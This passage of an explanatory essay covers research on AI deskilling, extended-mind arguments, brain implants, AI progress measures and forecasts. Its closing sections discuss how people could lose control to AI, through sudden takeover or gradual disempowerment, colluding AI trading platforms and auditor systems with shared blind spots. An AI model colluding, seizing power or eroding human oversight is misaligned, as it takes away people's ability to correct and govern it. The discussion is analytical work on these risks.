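A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted the procedures in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that is easier to collect but less well tested.

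| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

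This was not a direct replication. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors might look less carefully while AI is part of their routine and then recover, which would mean the Polish doctors had picked up a habit rather than lost a skill.

Starting with AI may even help doctors work without it later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI detection later did better on their own than conventionally trained ones, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

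### The MIT essay study

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine, and the third with no tools. Each person did three sessions while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with ChatGPT.

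The ChatGPT group showed the weakest brain connectivity, which is how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. Its members felt less ownership of their essays and were worse at quoting from them minutes later. Former ChatGPT users still showed weaker connectivity in the fourth session, which Kosmyna and colleagues took as a sign of accumulating "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) advise more caution about the essay study in *Comment on*. They calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants. The essay study's team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without fully explaining how it chose them or corrected for their number. With so many tests, some differences will appear by chance. The study also reports opposite results in two places for quoting in the fourth session. Weaker connectivity might only mean that participants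 were attending to something else or were less motivated.

Kosmyna and colleagues called *Your Brain on ChatGPT* preliminary from the start. On the project's website, they note that the participants came from a few neighbouring universities and that the results may not apply to other tasks. No direct replication seems to have appeared since. The study is interesting but too limited to show that chatbots damage the brain, though many people cite it as evidence that they do.

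### Larger trials of working without AI

The randomised trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) are better evidence. In the first trial, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and a control group solved them without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems. The former AI users solved 57% of these, and the control group solved 74%.

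The true gap is probably smaller. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed about a quarter of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, because weak participants in the AI group could get their answers from GPT-5. A second trial of 667 people avoided this problem by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in how often people gave up could have been due to chance.

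How people used the AI seems to matter more than whether they had it. In the second trial, those who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. These participants chose their own approach, so the difference might reflect motivation. But *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment that assigned the approach. Access to ordinary ChatGPT raised high-school students' marks in mathematics practice by 48% and lowered their marks in a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice marks without lowering exam marks.

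Most of these studies last minutes or weeks. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) reports one in which students who had studied with unrestricted ChatGPT remembered less after 45 days than those who had used traditional methods. By contrast, Yao cites a call centre where workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster than before they had it, even when it was out of service, apparently because they had learned from it.

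Yao reports that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A player still has to think when playing against a chess computer, whereas a coding assistant can do a student's exercise for them.

None of this establishes what is happening to whole populations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) explains that usage records show what people do with AI but not what they could do without it, while controlled studies test ability in narrow groups. The evidence suggests that people who let AI do the work for them tend to learn less from it, but how large the loss is and how long it lasts are uncertain.

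### Would an AI assistant pass Otto's test?

Suppose a woman has used the same AI assistant for a year. It records her appointments, her medical history and her arguments with her builder, and draws on this record when it answers her. Her assistant has the four features of Otto's notebook to different degrees.

She consults it about nearly everything it covers, so she uses it at least as regularly as Otto uses his notebook. Her access is good but not as good as his. Otto needs only enough light to read by, while she needs a charged phone, a connection and a paid account, and the service sometimes fails.

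The trust condition is harder for an AI assistant to meet. Otto automatically accepts what his notebook contains, with good reason, because he wrote it. A language model can state a false date as smoothly as a true one, so a sensible user checks anything important. The more she checks, the less the assistant resembles a memory. If she stops, it comes closer to meeting the condition, but she will believe more falsehoods. Some people have apparently stopped checking. Yao cites experiments by Shaw and Nave in which participants adopted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and reported more confidence even after the AI had made mistakes.

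Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the last feature, that Otto had consciously accepted the information in the past. When the assistant returns the builder's phone number that she gave it in March, it works much like Otto's notebook, but when it writes a new argument about who should pay for the roof, it produces something she has never accepted or even seen. On the 1998 conditions, her stored records are fairly good candidates for being part of her mind, but most of what the assistant generates is not.

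The company that runs the assistant can also change it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, then restored it for paying customers within days after many of them complained. Clark and Chalmers would answer, as they did about theft, that brains are vulnerable too. That is a good answer to the mere possibility of loss, but companies don't normally own people's brains and revise them on a commercial schedule. An update can also change how the assistant interprets its saved records without altering the records themselves. The same question about the builder could then get a different answer in April, whereas Otto finds the same 53rd Street address whenever he opens his notebook.

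Clark is fairly relaxed about such tools. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*, he applies his older view of people as natural-born cyborgs to AI and compares current fears about it with Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory. He points to research on the board game Go, where human players' moves became more original after superhuman programs appeared. He also says people need better habits for deciding what to trust, which he calls a kind of cognitive hygiene.

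The Go result is good evidence against the view that AI must make people passive. It is weaker evidence for a hybrid mind, because the players learned from the programs, as people learn from books and rivals, and then played without them.

### Dependence, influence and fusion

Claims that people have "merged" with AI usually conflate three relationships. A person *depends* on an AI system if she now does worse without it than if she had never used it. The system *influences* her if it changes what she believes, writes or decides. The two have *fused* if they form a single thinker, which Shi calls a cognitive individual.

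There is strong evidence that AI influences people's judgment. Yao cites a study in which doctors, including experienced radiologists, made more wrong diagnoses with incorrect AI advice than with no advice. In another, AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their answers more alike, so groups lost some of the knowledge that their members had and the AI lacked. Influence on this scale is important, but newspapers and persuasive friends also have it.

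Some evidence suggests that people become dependent on AI systems. It is strongest for people who ask for answers while they are still learning and weaker for experienced professionals, and nearly all of it is short-term.

Nobody has yet shown that a person and an AI system work as one mind. On average, a human-AI pair does not outperform its better member working alone, and people understand the machine's contribution less well than their own. An assistant's saved records come closest to joining the two, but they would only make one person's memory a little larger, and the company's model would remain outside it. The functional boundary between person and machine has certainly blurred, but credit is often hard to divide in human work too. Two songwriters still have separate minds even when nobody can say exactly which of them contributed which ideas to a song.

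### Does a pair stay a pair?

As an AI becomes more accurate, it gets harder for a person to improve on its answers. If the AI in the earlier example rises from 90% to 99% accuracy while she stays at 80%, they disagree on about 21 questions in every 100, and she is right on fewer than one of those. To improve on the AI, she has to settle more than 96% of the disagreements correctly. Most people in her position would get more answers right if they stopped overruling the AI, but they would then contribute nothing to the answers.

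Something like this may be happening in code review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public software projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People consistently reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. For contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their changes had always received less review than others', but the decline fits a broader pattern of less human review where there are more signs of automation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns against keeping a person "ceremonially 'in the loop'".

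People could instead move to the parts of the work where they are still better. A reviewer who can't improve the code may know what the customer wanted. Economists would add that a firm can gain from employing someone who is worse than the machine at *every* task, as long as machine time is scarce and the employee frees some of it for more valuable uses. But this is trade between separate parties, and it doesn't make the employee and the machine one mind. The firm's gain would also shrink as computing got cheaper.

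*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of such a division. AI agents built on OpenAI's models searched 15,495 records, chose the 420 papers and extracted the numbers. A Claude model audited samples of their decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the question, fixed the rules in advance, checked 30 papers at each stage and took responsibility for the conclusions. The AI agents did almost all of the reading, but the people's contribution is still easy to identify.

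## Which is nearer, a merged human or a superintelligent machine?

In the studies of human-AI pairs, nearly everyone used the AI through a screen and keyboard. Several companies want to replace the keyboard with a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Two of their best-known backers, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, also run companies that are trying to build more capable AI.

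The superintelligent machine looks nearer. Implants now let some paralysed people type, speak and use a computer, but no device has made a healthy person substantially more intelligent, and nobody has shown how one would. Forecasts for AI differ by decades, but AI systems are improving quickly at the kinds of work that superintelligence would involve.

### What would count as an arrival?

The definitions of merger and superintelligence need to be about equally strict. If any device connected to a nerve counted as merger, it would have happened decades ago with cochlear implants, which more than a million people have received. Chess computers would likewise count as superintelligence if any superhuman program did.

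A reasonable test for merger is whether a device physically joined to a healthy adult's nervous system makes her substantially better at many kinds of thinking than the same software on a phone would. The comparison with the phone matters because an implant that let her silently consult a chatbot would otherwise seem to have made her brilliant, when most of the benefit came from the chatbot.

The machine must be superintelligent in the usual sense, compared with people who have their ordinary tools but not the machine itself. One working example of either the merged human or the machine is enough, even if the public cannot buy it.

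### Who has an implant in late 2026?

Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016, inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. Software translates the activity the electrodes pick up into commands for a computer. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French summary of the company's own announcements, reports 21 participants worldwide at the end of January 2026, two years after the first operation. By November, the company claimed more than 30.

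That month, Neuralink also announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage study that a regulator uses to decide whether to approve a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant, which remains experimental. Neuralink had not said how many people would take part or when the trial would finish.

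Neuralink's progress has been slower than its publicity suggested. On the last day of 2025, Musk promised "high-volume production" and almost entirely automated surgery in 2026, according to *Elon Musk* in Becker's Hospital Review. Going by its own counts, the company operated on roughly one or two new participants a month during most of that year.

Synchron, an American rival, avoids opening the skull by feeding a mesh of electrodes through the jugular vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. Ten people in the United States and Australia received the first version and learned to send messages, shop and bank online without using their hands or voices. According to *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Synchron stopped recruiting for trials of its second version in November because of a fault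 in the cable between the implant and its electronics. The company said the fault posed no danger to patients and the FDA had not ordered the pause. It plans to redesign the whole hardware system before continuing, and will then need a larger trial before it can ask to sell the device.

Paradromics (2026), another American company, reports that the first person to receive its implant for long-term use, in June 2026, now speaks through a synthesised voice, sends texts and makes phone calls. China's regulator has gone further and approved a system from the Shanghai company Neuracle that restores some hand movement after spinal cord injury. Fierce Biotech's *Epia Neuro launches with BCI device to help stroke patients* (2026) describes this as the first commercial approval in the world. Counting Chinese patients and two decades of university trials, probably a few hundred people at most have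 ever had an implant that decodes their intentions.

Some of the best-controlled evidence comes from a device worn outside the body. Kandu's *BCI Study Published in Stroke* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a headset that detects when a stroke patient is trying to move a weak hand, and a motorised handpiece that then opens or closes the hand. After 12 weeks at home, about 56% of patients who used the device had made a gain large enough to matter in daily life, compared with about 10% of those who did ordinary exercises. However, Kandu makes the device, the main analysis covered only 62 people, and the trial stopped early because the results were good, which tends to exaggerate benefits.

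All of these devices restore functions lost to injury or disease. The closest thing to enhancement is a memory implant. Hampson and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a Hippocampal Neural Prosthetic to Facilitate Human Memory Encoding and Recall*, recorded activity in the hippocampus while people with epilepsy memorised images, then played back patterns associated with success. Memory scores rose by about a third. But the study included only a few patients, who already had electrodes in place for medical reasons. Epilepsy often damages memory, so it is unknown whether the method would help a healthy brain.

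### How fast are the implants?

University trials provide the most reliable figures for speech. Willett and colleagues (2023), in *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis*, decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, at 62 words a minute. The system got about 75% of words right with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Card and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, got 97.5% right with a vocabulary of the same size. Their participant, a man with ALS, held conversations at about 32 words a minute.

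The last column of the table assumes five letters to a word and one bit of information to a letter, for reasons explained below.

| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, imagined handwriting (2021) | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Implant, attempted speech (Card and colleagues) | 32 words a minute | 2.7 |
| Implant, imagined finger movements (Neuralink's figure) | up to 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
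| Implant, attempted speech (Willett and colleagues) | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Expert typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Clear public speaking | 160 words a minute | 13 |

Cursor control is closer to normal. Neuralink says an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second on its test, and several of its participants have reached this range. One passed 10 in his first week. These are the company's own measurements. A newsletter writer at The Drey Dossier complained in December 2026 that Neuralink had still not produced the peer-reviewed paper on its human results that it had promised the year before.

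Different cursor tests give different numbers, so each device is compared here with a mouse on the same test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports about 5 to 6 bits per second for an ordinary mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 for a non-invasive interface, less than a tenth of the mouse's speed. On Neuralink's test, the best users of its implant roughly match a mouse. Implants clearly have an advantage over this kind of non-invasive device, but a healthy person who can already use a mouse would gain very little from brain surgery that only matched its speed.

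### Why ten bits a second?

Musk expects better implants to do far more than a mouse can. He has said that people have a "bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow, and that Neuralink's purpose is to provide a connection fast enough that "we can be symbiotic with AI". In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) argue that the fingers are not what slows people down.

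They measure speed in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one item from about a million. They find the information rate of a task by asking how many meaningfully different things a person could have done in the time available.

An expert typist produces about ten characters a second. A letter chosen at random from 26 would carry almost 5 bits, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Hitting a key slightly harder adds no information because it doesn't change the text. Typists rely heavily on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

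In blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions, players study the cube before putting on a blindfold and solving it, which separates looking from moving. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or roughly 2^65, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second, and then spent slightly longer turning the pieces. If hand speed were the main limit, looking should have been much faster than solving.

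Zheng and Meister find similar rates in memory contests, laboratory tasks and video games. At 10 bits per second, an eight-hour day amounts to 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes. An ordinary phone photograph is about a hundred times as large. The light-sensitive cells in one eye can pass on more than a billion bits per second, but the brain discards nearly all of them.

People feel as if they think faster than 10 bits per second, which Zheng and Meister call the "Musk illusion". They explain that at this rate a person could do or think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and so feels as if she could do them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through any implant. According to Scientific American, Meister remarked that Musk could do this no faster than by telephone.

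### Is the estimate right?

The figure of 10 bits per second is only a rough central estimate. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Speech came to 39 in one study of 17 languages, while Zheng and Meister calculate 13 for listening to English. Such estimates depend heavily on how well the researcher's model predicts the next sound or letter, since a more predictable message contains less information. At 50 bits per second, the total for the working day would be 180 kilobytes, which is five times the total at 10 but still trivial beside the capacity implant makers hope for.

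A more basic objection is that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories.

Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, quantifies part of the omission. If the body had just 14 main groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, recording its posture ten times a second would take 14 × log₂10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. Angle runs Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest in fast implants. He also counts every possible posture as though the person had freely chosen it, but someone who reaches for a cup moves several joints with a single decision.

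Angle argues more convincingly that a slow message may still need a fast recorder. A speed camera has to photograph a whole car in detail to read a few characters on its number plate, and an implant may have to record from thousands of neurons to recover an intention of only a few bits. The limit is therefore no reason to build implants with fewer electrodes, though it does suggest that, past some point, adding more will make the reading more accurate without giving the user more to say.

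The biggest gap in these measurements is that they all come from people using ordinary bodies, so they could miss a faster stream of thought that never reaches the mouth or hands. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) calls the size of any such stream an open empirical question, although he doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster than behaviour. Brains evolved to control bodies, and some of their rhythms are nearly the same in small and large mammals, even though brain volume differs several thousandfold. Jiang suggests that brains keep to the timing of muscles, which is a plausible reason for doubt but not a measurement of the stream itself.

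### What could a wider channel change?

An implant could greatly help someone whose natural channels have failed. It could send a signal around a damaged spinal cord, or give the user of a robotic arm continuous control of grip and force where older systems offered only a few fixed commands. With enough precision, it could also restore some sense of touch. Angle objects to measuring these people's needs in bits. A blind person can have a camera describe her child's face in a sentence, but she may still want to see it.

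The benefit to a healthy person is much less obvious. An engineer who spends 48 minutes of an eight-hour day dictating instructions to AI agents would save 24 minutes with an implant that doubled her dictation speed. The implant would not help her decide what to ask for or read the agents' answers any faster.

Reading further into the brain also raises the problem of deciding which signals the user means to express. Jiang distinguishes between what an implant can record, what a computer can decode, and what the user is prepared to express. While a user looks for a word, her brain may prepare several candidates, and it may prepare a movement that she then cancels. A good enough implant could detect all of this. If the user has to decide which word she meant, her ordinary speed of decision limits the channel again. The software could guess without asking her, which would make the channel faster,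 but some of the output would no longer be her choice.

Sending skills into the brain may be harder still. A pianist's ability depends on the size and strength of her hands as well as her brain, and she built it by making mistakes and correcting them. Copying her brain activity into someone with different hands wouldn't produce the same music. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but doesn't expect it to replace practice. He leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas could be written directly into the brain.

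The bandwidth argument is also limited because speed and intelligence are different, which its supporters sometimes miss. A great mathematician probably types no faster than a competent secretary. An implant that improved memory or reasoning inside the brain could make someone cleverer without raising her output above 10 bits per second. The argument therefore counts against Musk's proposed faster connection, but much less against a device like the memory implant. Improving how a brain reasons is far harder than connecting it to a computer, though, and no current product attempts it.

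### Bostrom's doubts, twelve years later

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considered implants as a route to superintelligence and gave four main reasons for expecting other routes to succeed first.

The first objection was medical. Brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding, electrodes can move, and some Parkinson's patients with implants had done worse on tests of verbal fluency and memory. A paralysed person might reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy one would want a large benefit. More recently, some of the threads implanted in Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, pulled out of his brain tissue and weakened his control of the cursor, although engineers recovered much of it by changing the software. Neuralink says that it has recorded no serious harm from the device itself. If the larger trial confirms this, the medical objection will be weaker than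 it was in 2014, but it will still apply to healthy people.

Bostrom's second reason was that healthy people can get most of the benefits of an implant from a device outside the body. The eye already takes in millions of bits per second, and a large part of the brain interprets them. The spread of AI chatbots has since supported his argument. Hundreds of millions of people now use them, essentially all through their eyes, ears, voices and hands. These users get each improvement without surgery, which leaves less for an implant to add.

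He also argued that extra data would be of little use unless the brain could process it faster. Upgrading that processing would mean replacing most of what the brain does, and a device capable of that would already be a human-level AI, with no need to be implanted in anyone. This is the most important of the four arguments because it concerns whether the merged human or the superintelligent machine would come first. It implies that an implant powerful enough to make a person superintelligent would contain a machine about as capable by itself. Zheng and Meister's later survey fits this argument well. A small implant that greatly improved memory or attention would be a partial counterexample, and the epilepsy experiment is a reason not to dismiss that possibility.

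The fourth reason has held up less well. Bostrom pointed out that brains have no common file format, since each person's represents ideas in its own way. Machine learning has made this easier to deal with, because a program can learn one person's patterns from examples. Card and colleagues' system reached 99.6% accuracy on a 50-word vocabulary after half an hour of training data, but it was decoding attempts to move the mouth, and meaning is harder to decode. *Semantic Reconstruction of Continuous Language from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Tang et al., 2023) reports a decoder that needed about 16 hours of scans from each volunteer to recover the gist of stories. A decoder trained on other people's brains did little better than chance. Later work from the same laboratory has reduced the training time considerably.

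These advances came largely from AI, which suggests that the machine has the advantage. Better AI immediately helps implant makers decode brain signals, but better implants do very little to help people train AI models.

### How long a job can a machine finish?

METR's "time horizon" is one of the more useful measures of machine progress because its unit is easy to understand. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to an AI model. The model is less likely to succeed at tasks that take people longer, and researchers fit a curve to this relationship. The horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model might finish them in minutes.

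GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. GPT-5 reached roughly three and a half hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in about three years.

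METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The suite has too few long tasks, so small changes in which ones a model solves can change the result a lot. Mythos Preview's figure is therefore only a minimum. METR also found in March 2026 that its modelling had inflated recent values by up to 20%, which is small compared with the growth but affects estimates of the growth rate.

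Estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from 89 days, in METR's figures for the period since 2024, to about six and a half months for the full series since 2019. Several later estimates are near four months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times the last clear reading of 16 hours, so reaching it would take about seven doublings. A model would reach a one-year horizon in mid-2028 if each doubling took four months, or at the end of 2029 if each took six and a half.

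Even then, the machine would not necessarily be superintelligent. It would have an even chance of completing projects that take one skilled person a year, provided they could be defined and scored as neatly as METR's tasks. Real projects have unclear goals and involve difficult colleagues. The scale is also based on what people can do, so it can't easily measure work that no person could do, and the trend might not continue. Still, brain implants have no comparable trend, because none has made a healthy person cleverer.

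### When do forecasters expect AGI?

Most forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most mental work about as well as a capable person. Superintelligence is a much higher standard. A superintelligent machine would meet most definitions of AGI, so a date for AGI is roughly the earliest date for superintelligence. Superintelligence could follow months later if AGI speeds up AI research, or decades later if it doesn't.

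In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing one of the fastest paths, in which superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. In December 2025, the group's forecasters moved their own estimates to later dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), three of them, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimated that METR's horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

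On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast in late July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The dates are four years apart because the definitions differ, though both require only things that humans can do. The first requires one system to pass several set tests, including a form of the Turing test and a video game. The second adds harder tests, including assembling a complicated model car from its instructions.

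The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is much more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, said 2047. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

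Informed people disagree by more than twenty years, only partly because they define the terms differently. If the cautious panel is right, implant makers have decades to catch up, and it is harder to predict which will come first. They would still have to discover a way to enhance a healthy brain, then test it on healthy people while regulators watched for harm over many years. If Metaculus is right, they hardly have time for one more generation of hardware.

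Ashlee Vance, a journalist who has visited Neuralink dozens of times since 2018, still declines in *The Merge* to say how fast either technology will move. That caution is sensible about dates, but it is easier to judge which will come first, because that depends on how far each technology still has to go.

### What order do the enthusiasts expect?

Kurzweil forecasts that humans will merge with machines, but his timetable puts human-level AI first, in 2029, and the brain-to-cloud link in the 2030s.

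Altman seems to disagree because he uses "merge" in a broader sense. In his 2017 blog post "The Merge", he wrote that the merging of humans and machines had already started and was "a few years in". Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) notes that he was referring to the spread of phones, social media and search engines. Their spread is evidence of influence and dependence, but none of them crosses the bodily boundary. Altman's claim can be true in this broader sense even if no one ever has a useful brain implant.

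Sam Altman's company for the bodily kind of merger is Merge Labs, which announced $252 million of funding in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. It wants to connect to neurons with molecules and use ultrasound to send and receive information, which would avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. The molecules would still cross the bodily boundary, even if no surgeon opened the skull. Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026) says that the system would read brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood flow. Blood flow lags behind neural activity by a few seconds, which would be a serious handicap for conversation but less of one for tracking mood or attention.

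Merge Labs says that it thinks about its work "in decades rather than years", while OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If these timetables are taken at face value, Altman's own answer is that the machine is nearer. According to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, he has said that he would not have anything implanted in his own head, though he would like to be able to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it.

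Musk has a stronger reason to want merger soon, because he presents it as the way for people to keep up with AI. UNIAN reports that Neuralink plans to begin implanting healthy people by 2030 so that they can communicate with computers, chatbots and each other "even faster" than by speaking. Communicating somewhat faster than speech is conceivable if Zheng and Meister's higher figures are right. But a person who makes decisions at tens of bits per second would still be the slow part of any partnership with a superintelligent machine, however good the connection. And if Musk is right that we are already in the singularity, Neuralink is already late, since it has only a few dozen volunteers.

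### What if the machine makes merger possible?

Superintelligence might arrive first and then solve the problems that have held implants back. It could find safer materials, work out how brains store ideas and design an implant that improves reasoning. People who hope for merger could then accept every argument above and still hope for it, only a few years later. Kurzweil's predicted sequence is similar, since he expects advances in AI to speed up the biology and nanotechnology that his proposed brain-to-cloud connection depends on.

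This is possible, but intelligence would not remove every delay. Tissue takes time to heal around a device, and some side effects take years to appear. A superintelligent machine might simulate brains accurately enough to make trials unnecessary, but it would need measurements from living brains to build the simulation, and regulators would need a reason to trust it. No one knows how long this would take.

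If superintelligence came first, merging with it might serve little purpose. A person joined to such a machine would add little to its thinking, just as a weaker partner adds little to a very accurate AI. She could benefit enormously from its help, but she could get most of that help through a screen.

She might want the device anyway. Angle's defence of high-bandwidth implants is mostly about experience, and it would apply even more strongly in a world where machines did the work. She might want to see colours that no eye can detect, follow a proof that would otherwise take her years, or just keep up with her neighbours. Those are good reasons, but she would have to accept a device that no human engineer fully understood, from the only designer able to build it, and let it change the brain she uses to judge whether it is safe.

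## If no single moment marks the change, who stays in control?

Unlike a person considering such an implant, a society that hands over its work and decisions a little at a time may never have a specific moment when it can say no.

Whether the singularity is an event or a process affects which precautions would work. If it is an event, the urgent task is to stop one system, or the few people who control it, from seizing power at a particular time. Precautions against a sudden takeover may do little if the singularity is a process, because people could lose control without a fight, through steps that may each be harmless and even popular.

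### AI systems that check one another

Evans and colleagues expect the intelligence explosion to involve whole societies of people and AI agents. They think that fear of a single machine mind leads to "policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist", and they would put the effort into institutions instead.

Companies now shape their models' behaviour largely through human feedback. People rate answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that the method can work for billions of agents. Human societies don't rely on everyone being virtuous. A courtroom, for example, works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues want similar roles for AI agents, an approach they call "institutional alignment".

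They also want governments to run AI systems that check the AI systems used by companies and other branches of government. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might check whether another agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Otherwise, they say, American financial regulators will be relying on business graduates with Excel spreadsheets to catch AI trading platforms that collude.

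Such audits would be useful whether or not a single machine mind ever appears. But the fact that such a mind may never exist is a poor reason to neglect precautions against it, since people sensibly insure houses that will probably never burn down. Auditors built on the same model as the system they audit may also miss the same problems it does.

The courtroom comparison leaves out how people control the court. Voters can elect legislators who change the law, and a legislature can remove a corrupt judge. If AI systems filled most of the roles, every institution could follow all its rules while people lost the means to change them.

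### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that could run without them. If AI replaces that work and thought, they argue, people lose this protection and their votes and purchases count for less too, even if no AI system seeks power.

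In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. Companies mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. But a company that has a person check every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide, so even reluctant managers would hand decisions over to AI. People would also have less reason to spend years learning skills that AI might soon have, which would leave fewer skilled people to compete with it.

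As wages shrank, companies would earn less by serving households and more by supplying other automated businesses. People might still live comfortably on shares or state payments while directing a shrinking part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". In the worse case, "absolute disempowerment", land and energy would go to more profitable uses until people struggled to afford necessities.

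One account of culture treats ideas and customs as competing to spread. Until now, every idea has needed people to carry it, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with their communities. AI systems that write, recommend and consume culture could keep such a belief going.

A small early example is "Sydney", the volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so Sydney entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney's spread did little harm, but it happened partly because machines reproduce the personality so easily.

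Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that this need pushed rulers to provide schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and taxes on AI companies' profits could have the same effect. Automated armies would also lack soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean.

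The comparison with oil shows only a tendency. Norway has enormous oil revenues and is still a democracy, although it was already a democracy before it found the oil.

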